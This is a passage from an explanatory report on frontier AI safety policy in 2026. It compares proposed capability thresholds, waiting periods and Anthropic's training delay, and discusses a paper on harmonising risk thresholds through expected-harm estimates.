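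Outsiders cannot easily check either measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work, which the 14-day rule exempts, and what counts as capabilities work, which the rule forbids. The post adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its October share prospectus. If so, that statement is harder to fake than anything in the essay, because a false claim in a prospectus carries legal risk under securities law.

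| Proposal | What would set it off | Number | Force on 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's common limits | Perplexity and other measurements | No limit, only a forecast for 0.68 to 0.7 | None until developers agree |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Perplexity and other evaluations | None | None until developers agree |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | A level chosen by an agency | None | None without a law |
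| Amodei's waiting period | A much more capable model | 60 to 90 days | None without a law |
| Anthropic's waiting period | A new model that advances the frontier | 14 days | A company rule, on trial |
| Anthropic's training delay | The company's view of its own safety work | At least six weeks | In effect; the company decides when it ends |

Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes broadly overriding state laws. Under such a law, the California and New York duties could remain in force alongside a federal limit.

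The most serious objection concerns countries outside the law's reach. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. Whether he is right depends largely on how hard alignment is, which thresholds cannot determine. Even if he is, a country seeking such an agreement would still need something both sides could measure.

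### Should every company have the same minimum?

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) is the most detailed attempt to design common thresholds, and it came before both companies' proposals. It defines harmonisation as a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds of their own. Auditors could compare companies straight away, and a regulator could enforce the minimum later if it gained the necessary powers.

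For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the paper measures danger by expected harm. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success:

E[H] = N × P × h

In an invented example, 10,000 attempts a year, each with a 2 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm, give an expected harm of $200 million. If AI raises the attempts to 15,000 and the chance to 3 percent, expected harm rises to $450 million, so AI adds $250 million. The researchers then adjust for how the developer releases the model. If access for trusted users carries a fifth of the risk of public access, the added harm falls to $50 million. If publishing the weights triples the risk, it rises to $750 million. The same model can therefore be above or below the minimum depending on how it is released.

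An attack often has several stages, all of which must succeed. If each of five stages has an 80 percent chance of success, the attack succeeds 33 percent of the time. If a model raises each stage's chance to 90 percent, the attack succeeds 59 percent of the time. A test of any single stage would show only a modest improvement.

Applying this method to the companies' cyber thresholds gave mixed results. OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single threshold describe roughly the same harm, so Anterola and colleagues think a common minimum is feasible there. A model could still reach High without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, because High depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the harm expected to follow. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other companies. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, because the company dropped the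 category in February 2026 without ever having settled on one.

The researchers found too little evidence in biology to justify any number. For automated AI research, they propose a minimum based on the observed rate of progress. They think this minimum covers all three companies' wording. An auditor would choose a measure of progress, establish the earlier trend and check whether a new model breaks it.

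The main argument for common minimums is competition. If companies use thresholds that nobody can compare, one of them can adopt a weaker trigger while claiming to be as careful as its rivals, which gives the others a reason to follow. Some of the companies' promises already depend on what competitors do, and these would be easier to apply if everyone measured danger the same way. A common minimum would also weaken the excuse that caution only helps less careful rivals.

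However, a mistake in a shared standard affects everyone who uses it. The researchers start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model raised that by 1 percent, the extra harm would be $5 billion on the central estimate, with a range of $1 billion to $10 billion. A minimum of $3 billion could therefore be far too strict or far too lax. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their parameters as illustrations that better evidence should replace.

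A minimum standard can also become the level every company settles at. A company that now keeps a cautious threshold because it is unsure what outsiders would accept could lower it to the official minimum and call itself compliant. Models may also be dangerous in different ways, and a standard built around today's tests could be slow to catch a new kind of danger.

These objections are stronger against a shared threshold than against shared measurement. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method of analysis, and an agreed procedure, even an imperfect one, would at least set the method in advance. Developers could report the same measurements for a year or two, as OpenAI has begun to do with perplexity, before a legislature attaches a penalty to any particular value.
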